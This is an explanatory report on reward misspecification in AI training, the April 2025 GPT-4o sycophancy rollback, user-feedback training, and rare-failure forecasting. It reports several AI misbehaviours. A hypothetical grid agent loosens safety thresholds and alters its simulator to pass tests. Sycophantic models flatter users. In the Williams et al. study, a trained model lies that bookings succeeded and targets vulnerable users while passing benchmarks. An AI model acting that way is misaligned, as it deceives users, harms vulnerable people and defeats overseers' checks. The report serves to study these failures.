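One remedy they discuss is to cap the reward, which removes its heavy tail. But a cap can cause a different problem if real outcomes have heavy tails. In their example, an agent trades stocks. If its developers squeeze profits and losses into a narrow range, the left tail of its outcomes has no effect on its training, and the agent has no reason to avoid a loss far beyond that range.

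### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards that two openly available models gave. The smaller, based on the language model Pythia, had 1.4 billion parameters, and the larger, Starling 7B-alpha, had 7 billion. The researchers used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random text, each 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) long. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

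Pythia's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text were approximately normal, so they had light tails. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. But Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the scores for Llama's text, because that text is closer to what a language model produces in training.

Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for text that Starling would score very highly. The highest-scoring text they found was so unlikely under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 to the KL divergence. By their figures for the two rewards, this would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The exploit in the theorem therefore required far too much KL divergence to be worthwhile here, though nobody can search all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.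 Larger reward models may also behave differently.

A more basic difficulty is that Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the reward, while the theorems concern the tail of the error. They argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error, and that the exception, in which true value and error both have heavy tails that cancel, is unusual. But a proxy that misses rare, severe harms produces this exception. Suppose a proxy records +1.2 every time action B, from the start of this reference, is used. The recorded scores have no tail, but once in 1,000 uses the true value is −2,000 and the proxy is wrong by about 2,001. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the more general point that if the measure never takes extreme values, the upper tail of the error is essentially the lower tail of the true value. A light-tailed distribution of rewards is therefore weak evidence against rare, severe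 harm.

The measurements don't explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw performance fall as training got stronger. If tails are light and the error is independent of the true value, stronger training should keep helping. The reward models in that experiment might have had heavy-tailed errors, but Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the error and the true value are not independent.

### When the error depends on the true value

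In practice, errors in the learned reward are probably not independent of an answer's true quality. People who compare answers may prefer one that is confident but subtly wrong, and its reward is then much too high because they missed the flaw. Unusual answers may also be both riskier and harder to judge.

Light tails are not enough to make selection safe when the error can depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is normal with a variance of 1, and the error averages zero at every value. The error has a variance of 4 for ordinary answers, with values between −1 and 1, and the reward is exactly right for all others. Strong selection achieves nothing here, even though the reward is more accurate overall than it would be with the same error everywhere. High rewards go to ordinary answers with large positive errors, because excellent answers have no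 such errors to raise their scores.

Selection can also do harm. Suppose that 999 answers in 1,000 are worth +1, and people judge them with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The other answer is worth −10, and its kind is so hard to judge that the errors have a standard deviation of 10. The errors average zero for both kinds.

| Reward must exceed | Harmful share of the answers that qualify | Average true value of those answers |
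|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0.1% | +0.99 |
| 3 | 0.4% | +0.95 |
| 4 | 6% | +0.38 |
| 5 | 68% | −6.5 |
| 6 | 99.5% | −9.9 |

Reward and true value have a positive correlation of about 0.3 before any selection, so the reward looks like a usable proxy. But most of the answers that pass a reward threshold of 5, about 1 in 10,000, are harmful, even though harmful answers are rare before selection.

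El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that stricter selection by a proxy can lower the average true value of the selected answers without limit. In their example, answers range from neutral to arbitrarily harmful. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse answers. Strong selection favors the answers with the heaviest error tail, which in this case are the worst ones.

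El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever the system has already shown. The measure of success matched the true goal except that it underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the correlation between the two was 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure got 61,099 on it but only 986 on the true goal, where the highest score of any version was 56,539. They caution that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems.

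Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out two further cases of dependence. If value and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected true value at high rewards is approximately the reward multiplied by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They prove this for true values that vary more than the errors, where the multiplier is always positive. Outside that case, the formula gives a negative multiplier when c is below −a. But reward and true value are then negatively correlated from the start, which an ordinary sample of answers would reveal. The dependence in the table above is more dangerous because it appears only at the highest rewards.

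In the second case, the error has a heavy tail and is largest where the true value is smallest. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value falls to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster if the error's tail is lighter. The weight of the tail is therefore not enough to judge whether selection is safe, because the outcome also depends on which answers have the large errors.

### Rewards that leave something out

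A different model has no random error. In this model, the true value depends on several features of the world, such as the accuracy, clarity and safety of an answer, but the reward depends on only some of them.

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about rewards that omit some of the features that matter. They assumed that each feature has a lowest possible level, and that more of any feature is better but uses more of a fixed supply of resources. They proved that as the reward approaches its maximum, every omitted feature falls to its lowest level. If an omitted feature were still above that level, the optimizer could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature included in the reward, so the reward would not yet be at its maximum.

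Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates this with two features, x and y. The true value is x + y, neither can go below zero, and the budget requires

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best possible outcome is x = y = 3.32, with a true value of 6.64. Starting from (3, 3), which has a true value of 6, we maximize x alone. The intermediate rows show one possible path.

| x | y | True value, x + y |
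|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first x grows by using the unused part of the budget, and the true value rises with it. After that, x can rise only if y falls, and each unit of x requires a larger cut in y. In the last step, y falls by 1 and x rises by only 0.08. If y is a safety margin that matters only in rare emergencies, an evaluator who watches x sees an improvement in every row.

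The theorem alone does not prove that maximizing the reward is harmful, since the omitted features might not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore added a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that trading one feature for another forever will eventually push the true value below any chosen level. They showed that under this condition, some omitted feature can always bring the true value below that level if the feature can fall far enough.

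Neth objects that the result depends heavily on the proviso. From (2, 2), which is worth 4, maximizing x alone leads to the same end point, worth 4.25, a small improvement because y cannot fall below zero. He also objects that compactness rules out any limit on how bad things can get. Yet maximizing the wrong thing can clearly be harmful even with such a limit.

He proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal balance* holds when the best possible outcomes keep at least one omitted feature above its lowest level. Maximizing the reward then always misses those outcomes. *Actual balance* holds when some omitted feature is above its lowest level today, and every possible outcome with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present. Maximizing the reward is then worse than doing nothing. The example satisfies actual balance from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2), so maximizing the same reward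 can be harmful in a world that already has a good balance and helpful in a worse one.

Neth's repair makes the argument much more plausible, but it still concerns the end point of optimization and does not predict how soon the true value starts to fall. The model also assumes that increasing one feature always uses resources that could have gone to another. This may be false early in training, because a clearer answer can also be more accurate.

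### Limiting the optimization

Both models support stopping before the reward reaches its maximum. The simplest limit applies when a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Whatever the errors in the reward, this can raise the probability of any kind of answer by at most a factor of n. If a severe harm has a probability of one in a million under the original model and a break-even probability of 1 in 10,000, choosing the best of 100 answers cannot push it past that level. The developer needs evidence for the one-in-a-million figure, and by the rule of three that takes about 3 million answers without that harm.

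A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection. With a KL divergence of 1, the probability of a harm can rise from one in a million to almost 1 in 10. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence instead. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so it penalizes making very rare outcomes common far more heavily. The exploit above has a KL divergence of 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. With a chi-squared divergence of 1, the probability of the one-in-a-million harm can rise to at most about 1 in 1,000.

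Laidlaw and colleagues start from a reward that correlates with true value under the original model's behavior. They prove that a chi-squared penalty then gives a guaranteed lower bound on the improvement in true value. A bound of this kind follows in two steps. Measure the reward and the true value in standard deviations under the original model, and let r be their correlation. The reward then equals r times the true value plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². A chi-squared divergence of D can shift the average of any quantity by at most √D of its standard deviations. Therefore

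gain in true value ≥ [gain in reward − √((1 − r²) × D)] / r.

With D = 1 and a reward gain of 0.8, the true gain is at least 0.40 if the correlation is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.5, the lower bound falls to −0.13, so an improvement is no longer guaranteed.

In experiments on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on how often a model reached each situation kept the true reward from falling below its starting level. The chi-squared penalty often achieved a higher true reward than the KL penalty. Left tails can still undermine the guarantee, because it depends on an accurate estimate of r. If the sample used to estimate r contains none of the severe harms, the estimate may be too high and the bound too optimistic.

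El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest how strictly one can select by a proxy when its error has a power-law tail and the true value has an upper limit. True value starts to fall when the selected share drops to about √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true value. With a correlation of 0.99, that share is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. This is a rough guide for one setting. When both the error and the true value had power-law tails, true value began to fall only under much stricter selection.

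A 2026 result considers very capable systems. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed reward based on outcomes. They prove that keeping such an agent safe takes at least a certain amount of information about what people want:

bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × K.

Attainability is the highest chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any single outcome if it tried. K grows as safe outcomes become harder to find. Marklund and colleagues think the total amount of data needed would be prohibitive, because a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, and describing each one might take terabytes.

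That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If K is 2.3 bits and attainability is one in a billion (both guesses), the requirement is about 290 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but people and reward models constantly generalize from one outcome to another. A second version lets groups of outcomes share the same value, but still assumes that nothing learned about one group applies to another.

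They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: however little information the reward carries, some reward and some limited amount of optimization improve on the starting point. The law requires that the set of possible behaviors be finite and that some of the equally good starting behaviors turn out better than others. The result is encouraging, but it does not show how much optimization is right.

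Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot find the point where further optimization becomes harmful in advance, because nobody can write down a general-purpose system's true goal and compare it with the reward. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. Their argument supports leaving a margin of safety but does not establish where the limit should be. They also treat harmful over-optimization as a plausible default, which extrapolates from theorems about a few specific distributions.

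### Measuring the error and finding what is missing

Even if developers cannot measure the full distribution of the error, they can measure part of it by having careful judges grade a sample of answers and comparing the grades with the rewards. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between the two over a moving window of recent answers. The correlation stays near 1 when the reward is working well, and a drift toward zero or below is a warning sign.

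This warning can be a false alarm, because the correlation also falls toward zero in the benign case, where the true value is still rising. The average grade therefore matters as well. The warning can also miss a rare harm, because a window of 300 answers, like 300 trials of action B, will most likely contain no example of a harm that occurs once in 1,000.

Grading the answers with the highest rewards is much more informative. In the example with the hard-to-judge answers, a developer could generate 100,000 answers without releasing any of them, and about ten would have a reward above 5. Since 68% of answers with rewards that high are harmful, the chance that all ten are harmless is about 1 in 85,000. This works only if the judges can recognize the harm. If they make the same mistakes as the people whose choices trained the reward model, the top answers will look excellent to them too.

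Grading cannot reveal a harm that the graders were never asked to consider, so developers also have to look for omitted features directly. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for reducing outages and passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent can therefore reduce outages by loosening the thresholds and keep passing the tests by altering the simulator. Both changes raise the reward but make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

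Neth's actual balance gives a useful test for such cases, which is whether the world would be worse than it is now if a feature the reward leaves out fell to its lowest level. It clearly would be for the grid's safety thresholds, so the operator should add them to the reward or put them beyond the agent's control. Using several rewards at once also helps, though Neth points out that all of them may omit a feature that nobody can measure.

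He also suggests stopping whenever things start to get worse, which requires only a general sense of whether the true value is rising or falling. That may be enough for harms that build up gradually, but on the grid, the number of outages would keep falling until the blackout.

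## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and rare harms to users

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the language model that then ran its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' approval, and most of the people who tried it before release seemed to like it. Flattery is at worst an annoyance for most users, but a chatbot that agrees with someone who is delusional, suicidal or about to do something reckless can be dangerous, and approval ratings are a very poor measure of that danger.

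### What OpenAI changed and why it released the update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The relative weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

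The checks before release gave mixed results:

| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations: fixed sets of test questions on math, coding, personality and so on | Generally good | OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy |
| A/B test: a small number of users get the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with other people's | Users seemed to like it | Too little detail to reveal sycophancy |
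| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users and some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The company therefore had to choose between good metrics and the subjective impressions of a few testers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

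The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said the update had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people the update harmed. The episode is good evidence that the tests could miss a dangerous behavior, but not that four days of exposure injured many people.

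### An experiment with simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a model on user approval. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In most settings, the simulated user rated each conversation from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

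In four kinds of conversation, simulated users talked about their problems as they would with a therapist, asked for help with a booking that always failed, asked whether to try something harmful, or asked about politics. In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad answers under certain conditions. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use and theft and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

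The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic. They described 98% of users as independent people, who rated sound advice highly. The other 2% were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and rated encouragement highly. The trained model encouraged the harmful behavior of the vulnerable 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. Training rewarded the model for telling the two groups apart, because it could get the highest average rating only by treating them differently.

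The model also learned to single out vulnerable users without being told they were gullible. In a follow-up experiment, half of the users were vulnerable and the only clue to which ones was their favorite color. The model learned to give harmful answers to those who liked red. In another, the opening messages contained no clue, so the model had to infer a user's type from the rest of the conversation. It made many mistakes, but 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

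Standard tests revealed none of this. Williams and colleagues ran the model trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable through two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language, and its scores were no different from the original model's. The benchmark questions contained none of the clues that set off the harmful answers.

Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. Adding safety examples did little to reduce harmful answers in the therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, though, the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead of lying about the failure.

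All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic. They did not try to measure how often real users would reward harmful answers, but their experiment shows that a small minority who do so can be enough for a model to learn to give such answers. The same problem appeared in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment doesn't show that the GPT-4o update singled anyone out, since OpenAI describes a change in the model's general behavior.

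### Why average approval missed the harm

Suppose that 98% of users rate a chatbot at 7 out of 10 both before and after an update. The other 2% rated it at 4 when it challenged their worst ideas, and rate it at 9 now that it agrees with those ideas. The update harms these users, but their higher ratings raise the average from 6.94 to 7.04.

An average rating can hide harm even when the harmed users complain. If the 2% of users who are harmed lower their rating from 4 to 1 while everyone else's rises from 7 to 7.1, the average still rises from 6.94 to 6.98. A developer could notice the drop by looking at the harmed users' ratings separately, but would first have to identify those users.

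Unlike the heavy-tailed reward model errors described in the previous section, the error here depends on who is using the chatbot, and it can be small on the rating scale even when the harm is severe. A thumbs-up from someone in a psychotic episode counts as much as one from someone who got a good recipe.

### How many users show signs of severe distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many people show signs of severe distress in their conversations with ChatGPT. The shares below come from that publication. The numbers of people assume 800 million weekly users, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* did for the same calculation.

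| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. When a condition is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users for psychosis or mania, those mistakes would account for about 70% of the 560,000. The system also misses some people in distress, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

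These estimates indicate how many people might be badly affected if a new version of ChatGPT handled such conversations worse than the old one. They do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People had psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, and any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who experience them.

A test can easily miss users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. At a rate of 0.07%, a random sample of 1,000 weekly users has a 50% chance of including none of them. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70, but their ratings would have almost no effect on the average.

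A break-even calculation shows how much harm would outweigh a small benefit to everyone else. Suppose, as a guess, that a sycophantic version makes things worse for 1 in 100 of the people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 1 in 143,000 weekly users. If the other users each gain the equivalent of one pleasant minute a week compared with the old version, the harm equals the benefit if each person harmed loses about 143,000 minutes, or 99 days, of healthy life. A severe psychotic episode could plausibly take away more than that. The result depends heavily on the guess of 1 in 100, which the evidence on cause does not settle.

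### Do chatbots cause severe distress?

Most clinical evidence comes from doctors' notes. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) reports that a Danish team screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found 38 for whom chatbot use appeared to have been harmful, most often by worsening delusions. In Aarhus University's *New research*, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard calls these cases the tip of the iceberg, because the team could count only what staff had written down. He also says that growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase in cases. The researchers emphasize that their study does not show a direct causal link.

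A team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee examined individual cases and found 187 mentions of AI use in the records of 73 people, according to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026). The team classified 28 of these people as having "AI psychosis", meaning that contact with a chatbot had made their condition worse and they had trouble telling what was real. They made up 0.013% of everyone who had received psychiatric care at the center. The team judged that the chatbot had reinforced already distorted ideas in 18 cases and was itself the object of the delusion in six. In three cases it seemed to have triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person, and in one it had helped build the delusional story.

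This was the first psychotic episode for 17 of the 28 patients (61%), compared with 18% of those who had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports a suggestion that people in a first episode may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that validates distorted beliefs. The 28 patients did not differ from the others in hospital admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts, according to Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026), so a developer could not easily identify such users from their medical history. But people who are becoming ill may also turn to chatbots more, and doctors may ask more questions about a first episode. Either would raise the 61% even if chatbots had caused none of the episodes.

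Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described a woman with no history of psychosis who became delusional during intense chatbot use. One of them, Karthik Sarma, calls the link between chatbot use and psychosis a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. His team is studying chat logs with Stanford University to see which comes first. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports on an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced the beliefs of delusional users. In Štandard's *Scientists warn chatbots may deepen psychosis* (2026), Hamilton Morrin of King's College London believes chatbots do worsen existing problems, but says it is not yet clear whether AI can trigger a new psychosis.

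Court cases have added detailed allegations but little evidence about whether chatbots cause such harms in general. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more suits filed against OpenAI in October 2026, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old and two on behalf of people who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. In an earlier case over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm (quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). The case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, was settled on undisclosed terms, according to *Исследование* (2026), so the question of cause was left undecided. Even a verdict against a company would concern one person's injury and would not show how often such injuries occur.

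On this evidence, chatbots probably worsen delusions in some people who already have them or are developing them. A few cases are consistent with a chatbot starting an illness in a healthy person, but nobody has a sound estimate of how often either happens.

A/B tests could provide better evidence, because they assign versions of a chatbot to users at random. A developer could compare how many users of each version show signs of psychosis or mania, as well as how many press thumbs-up. If 0.07% of users normally show such signs in a given week, a test would need about 34,000 users per version for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 2.4 million per version for a 10% increase. A service with 500 million weekly users has enough for either test, but running one would expose people to a version that may be harmful. A rise in flagged conversations also might not mean that more users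 had become ill, since people could simply find one version easier to confide in.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Developers want to predict rare failures before millions of people use a model. If a model gives 1,000 answers without a failure, the rule of three says its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 300 failures in 100,000 answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from the same 1,000 queries by measuring how close each one comes to producing a failure.

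A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one tomorrow. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. Their forecast has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive in real use.
2. Estimate p for each query, either by generating many answers and counting the harmful ones or by calculating the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful text.
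3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share S of test queries that score at least that high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
5. To forecast the riskiest of n future queries, set S to 1/n, find ψ from the line, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share above a high score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. As a result, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

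Here is an invented example. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth riskiest has a 1 in 1 million chance of a harmful answer and the riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The value of −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. Continuing at that rate gives:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Chance that it produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1 million |
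| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who generated one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failure. According to the forecast, someone among a million users may ask a question that produces a harmful answer one time in 15.

The same line can forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in n queries, which is

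1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

A harmful answer can be likely across many queries even if no single query is especially risky. If each of a million queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, about ten will get one.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic's models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, they generated up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make it. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close.

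The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. But a developer deciding whether the probability of a severe failure is above the break-even level would need a wide margin of safety.

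The method still did better than a simpler one that assumes all the queries' scores follow a bell curve. The simpler method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the true risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a harmful model.

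Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. Such questions differ greatly from a conversation with someone in distress, and the researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in conversation.

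The method's main weakness is its assumption that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ. Real users may change how they use a chatbot, and people who want harmful answers may adapt their questions to each new model. The researchers also tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the sample size, while a large chatbot may receive billions of queries.

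This weakness could be serious when a harm is concentrated in a small group. Suppose a model is dangerous only to people with signs of psychosis or mania. Half of all random samples of 1,000 users would include none of them. In those samples, the ten riskiest queries would come from other users, and the line would describe the wrong group. The model that Williams and colleagues trained would pass such a test if the queries lacked the clues it had learned to recognize.

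It is better to test the vulnerable group separately. A random sample would need about 1.4 million users to include 1,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, but a developer can assemble 1,000 such conversations from past use or with help from clinicians. It can then forecast the worst answers within that group and adjust for the group's size. The test has to include long conversations, because a delusion may build up over hundreds of messages. Continuing to measure after release would also help, because the sample would then include new kinds of use.

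The forecast also requires someone to define the harmful behavior in advance. OpenAI would have had to define and measure sycophancy before using the forecast to catch the problem in April 2025, and none of its release tests did that.

### Changes to release testing

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking a release if testers have a poor impression of it, even when A/B tests look good, a policy that would have applied to the April update. It also planned to let volunteers try some new versions before release and to announce even small updates.

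In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. Its tests now include conversations chosen because they are likely to produce bad answers, so a small test finds many more such answers than a random sample of the same size would. On more than 1,000 of these conversations about mental health, an updated version of GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released in August. In difficult mental health conversations, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o.

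These results come from OpenAI and measure whether answers follow its guidelines, not what happens to the people who receive them. The clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable. Because the test conversations are deliberately difficult, multiplying the remaining 8% failure rate by 560,000 people would not reliably show how many get a bad answer each week. In ordinary use, OpenAI estimates that undesirable answers in difficult mental health conversations fell by 65%, but it did not publish the starting rate.

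## Faster science and the risk of engineered pandemics

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days, which nobody can do with a scientific discovery. Most people, including most economists who study innovation, assume that faster science is good for the world. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) tested that assumption against the danger that advances in biology may let small groups or even individuals engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. Clancy led a grant program at the foundation Open Philanthropy to speed up science, so a negative result would have counted against his own work.

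Clancy asks about general measures, such as better peer review or easier immigration for scientists, which speed up useful and dangerous research alike. A funder can turn down an obviously risky project, but it is hard to foresee how research will eventually be used. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gives the example of video games, which created demand for the fast parallel chips that language models later needed.

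### A year without science

Clancy estimates the value of a year of science by comparing the normal world with an imagined one in which science stops for a year and then resumes. If an extra year of progress is worth about as much as an average one, the same estimate shows whether speeding science up is worthwhile.

In Clancy's main model, biology will have advanced enough about 15 years from now for small groups to make such viruses. This starts a period he calls the time of perils, in which everyone has an additional probability d of dying each year. Pausing science delays the start of this period by a year.

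The benefits arrive much more slowly. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person worldwide, whereas an engineered virus could spread everywhere within weeks or months. After those 74 years, a year of science permanently raises everyone's income by 0.25% and provides a little over half of a normal year's progress in life expectancy.

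He first works out the break-even level of d for a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild. Let U be the value of a lifetime. An extra year of science exposes the child to one more year of danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is d × 2U. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit. If higher income improves that life by a fraction x and better health by a fraction y, science breaks even when

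d × 2U = (x + y) × U, or d = (x + y) / 2.

Clancy values a year of healthy life at 2 units, on a scale where 0.25% more income for a year adds 0.0025 units, so x is 0.125%. A year of science adds about 0.19 years to a life expectancy of 72.8, so y is about 0.26%. These values give a break-even mortality of about 0.2% a year. Clancy thinks x and y are unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two, which puts break-even mortality between 0.1% and 0.4% a year.

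His two full models cover the whole world population and give similar answers. The simpler one assumes constant population growth and breaks even at 0.15%. The other tracks survival at each age, allows medical progress to slow down, and breaks even at 0.13%. COVID-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021, so the new danger would have to kill a larger share than that every year to outweigh the benefits of faster science.

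### What the forecasters expected

Clancy took his estimates of the danger from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. He used the answers of up to 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accuracy on short-term questions, and 14 biosecurity experts. Participants made forecasts alone, debated them within their own group and then with the other group, and revised them. The two groups still disagreed sharply.

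| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050 that an engineered pandemic kills over 1% of humanity | 1.5% | 8% |
| The same by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Added yearly mortality in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Equivalent in additional pandemics as deadly as COVID-19 in 2021 | One every 48 years | One every 2.5 years |
| Yearly probability of human extinction in the time of perils | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,400 |

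The first two rows are the groups' median forecasts, and Clancy derived the others. From each group's answers, he estimated the yearly probability of an engineered pandemic before and after the danger begins. For the experts, it rises from 0.18% to 0.58%. He then assumed that a pandemic killing between 1% and 10% of humanity would kill 2% on average, and that a larger one would kill 20% unless it killed everyone.

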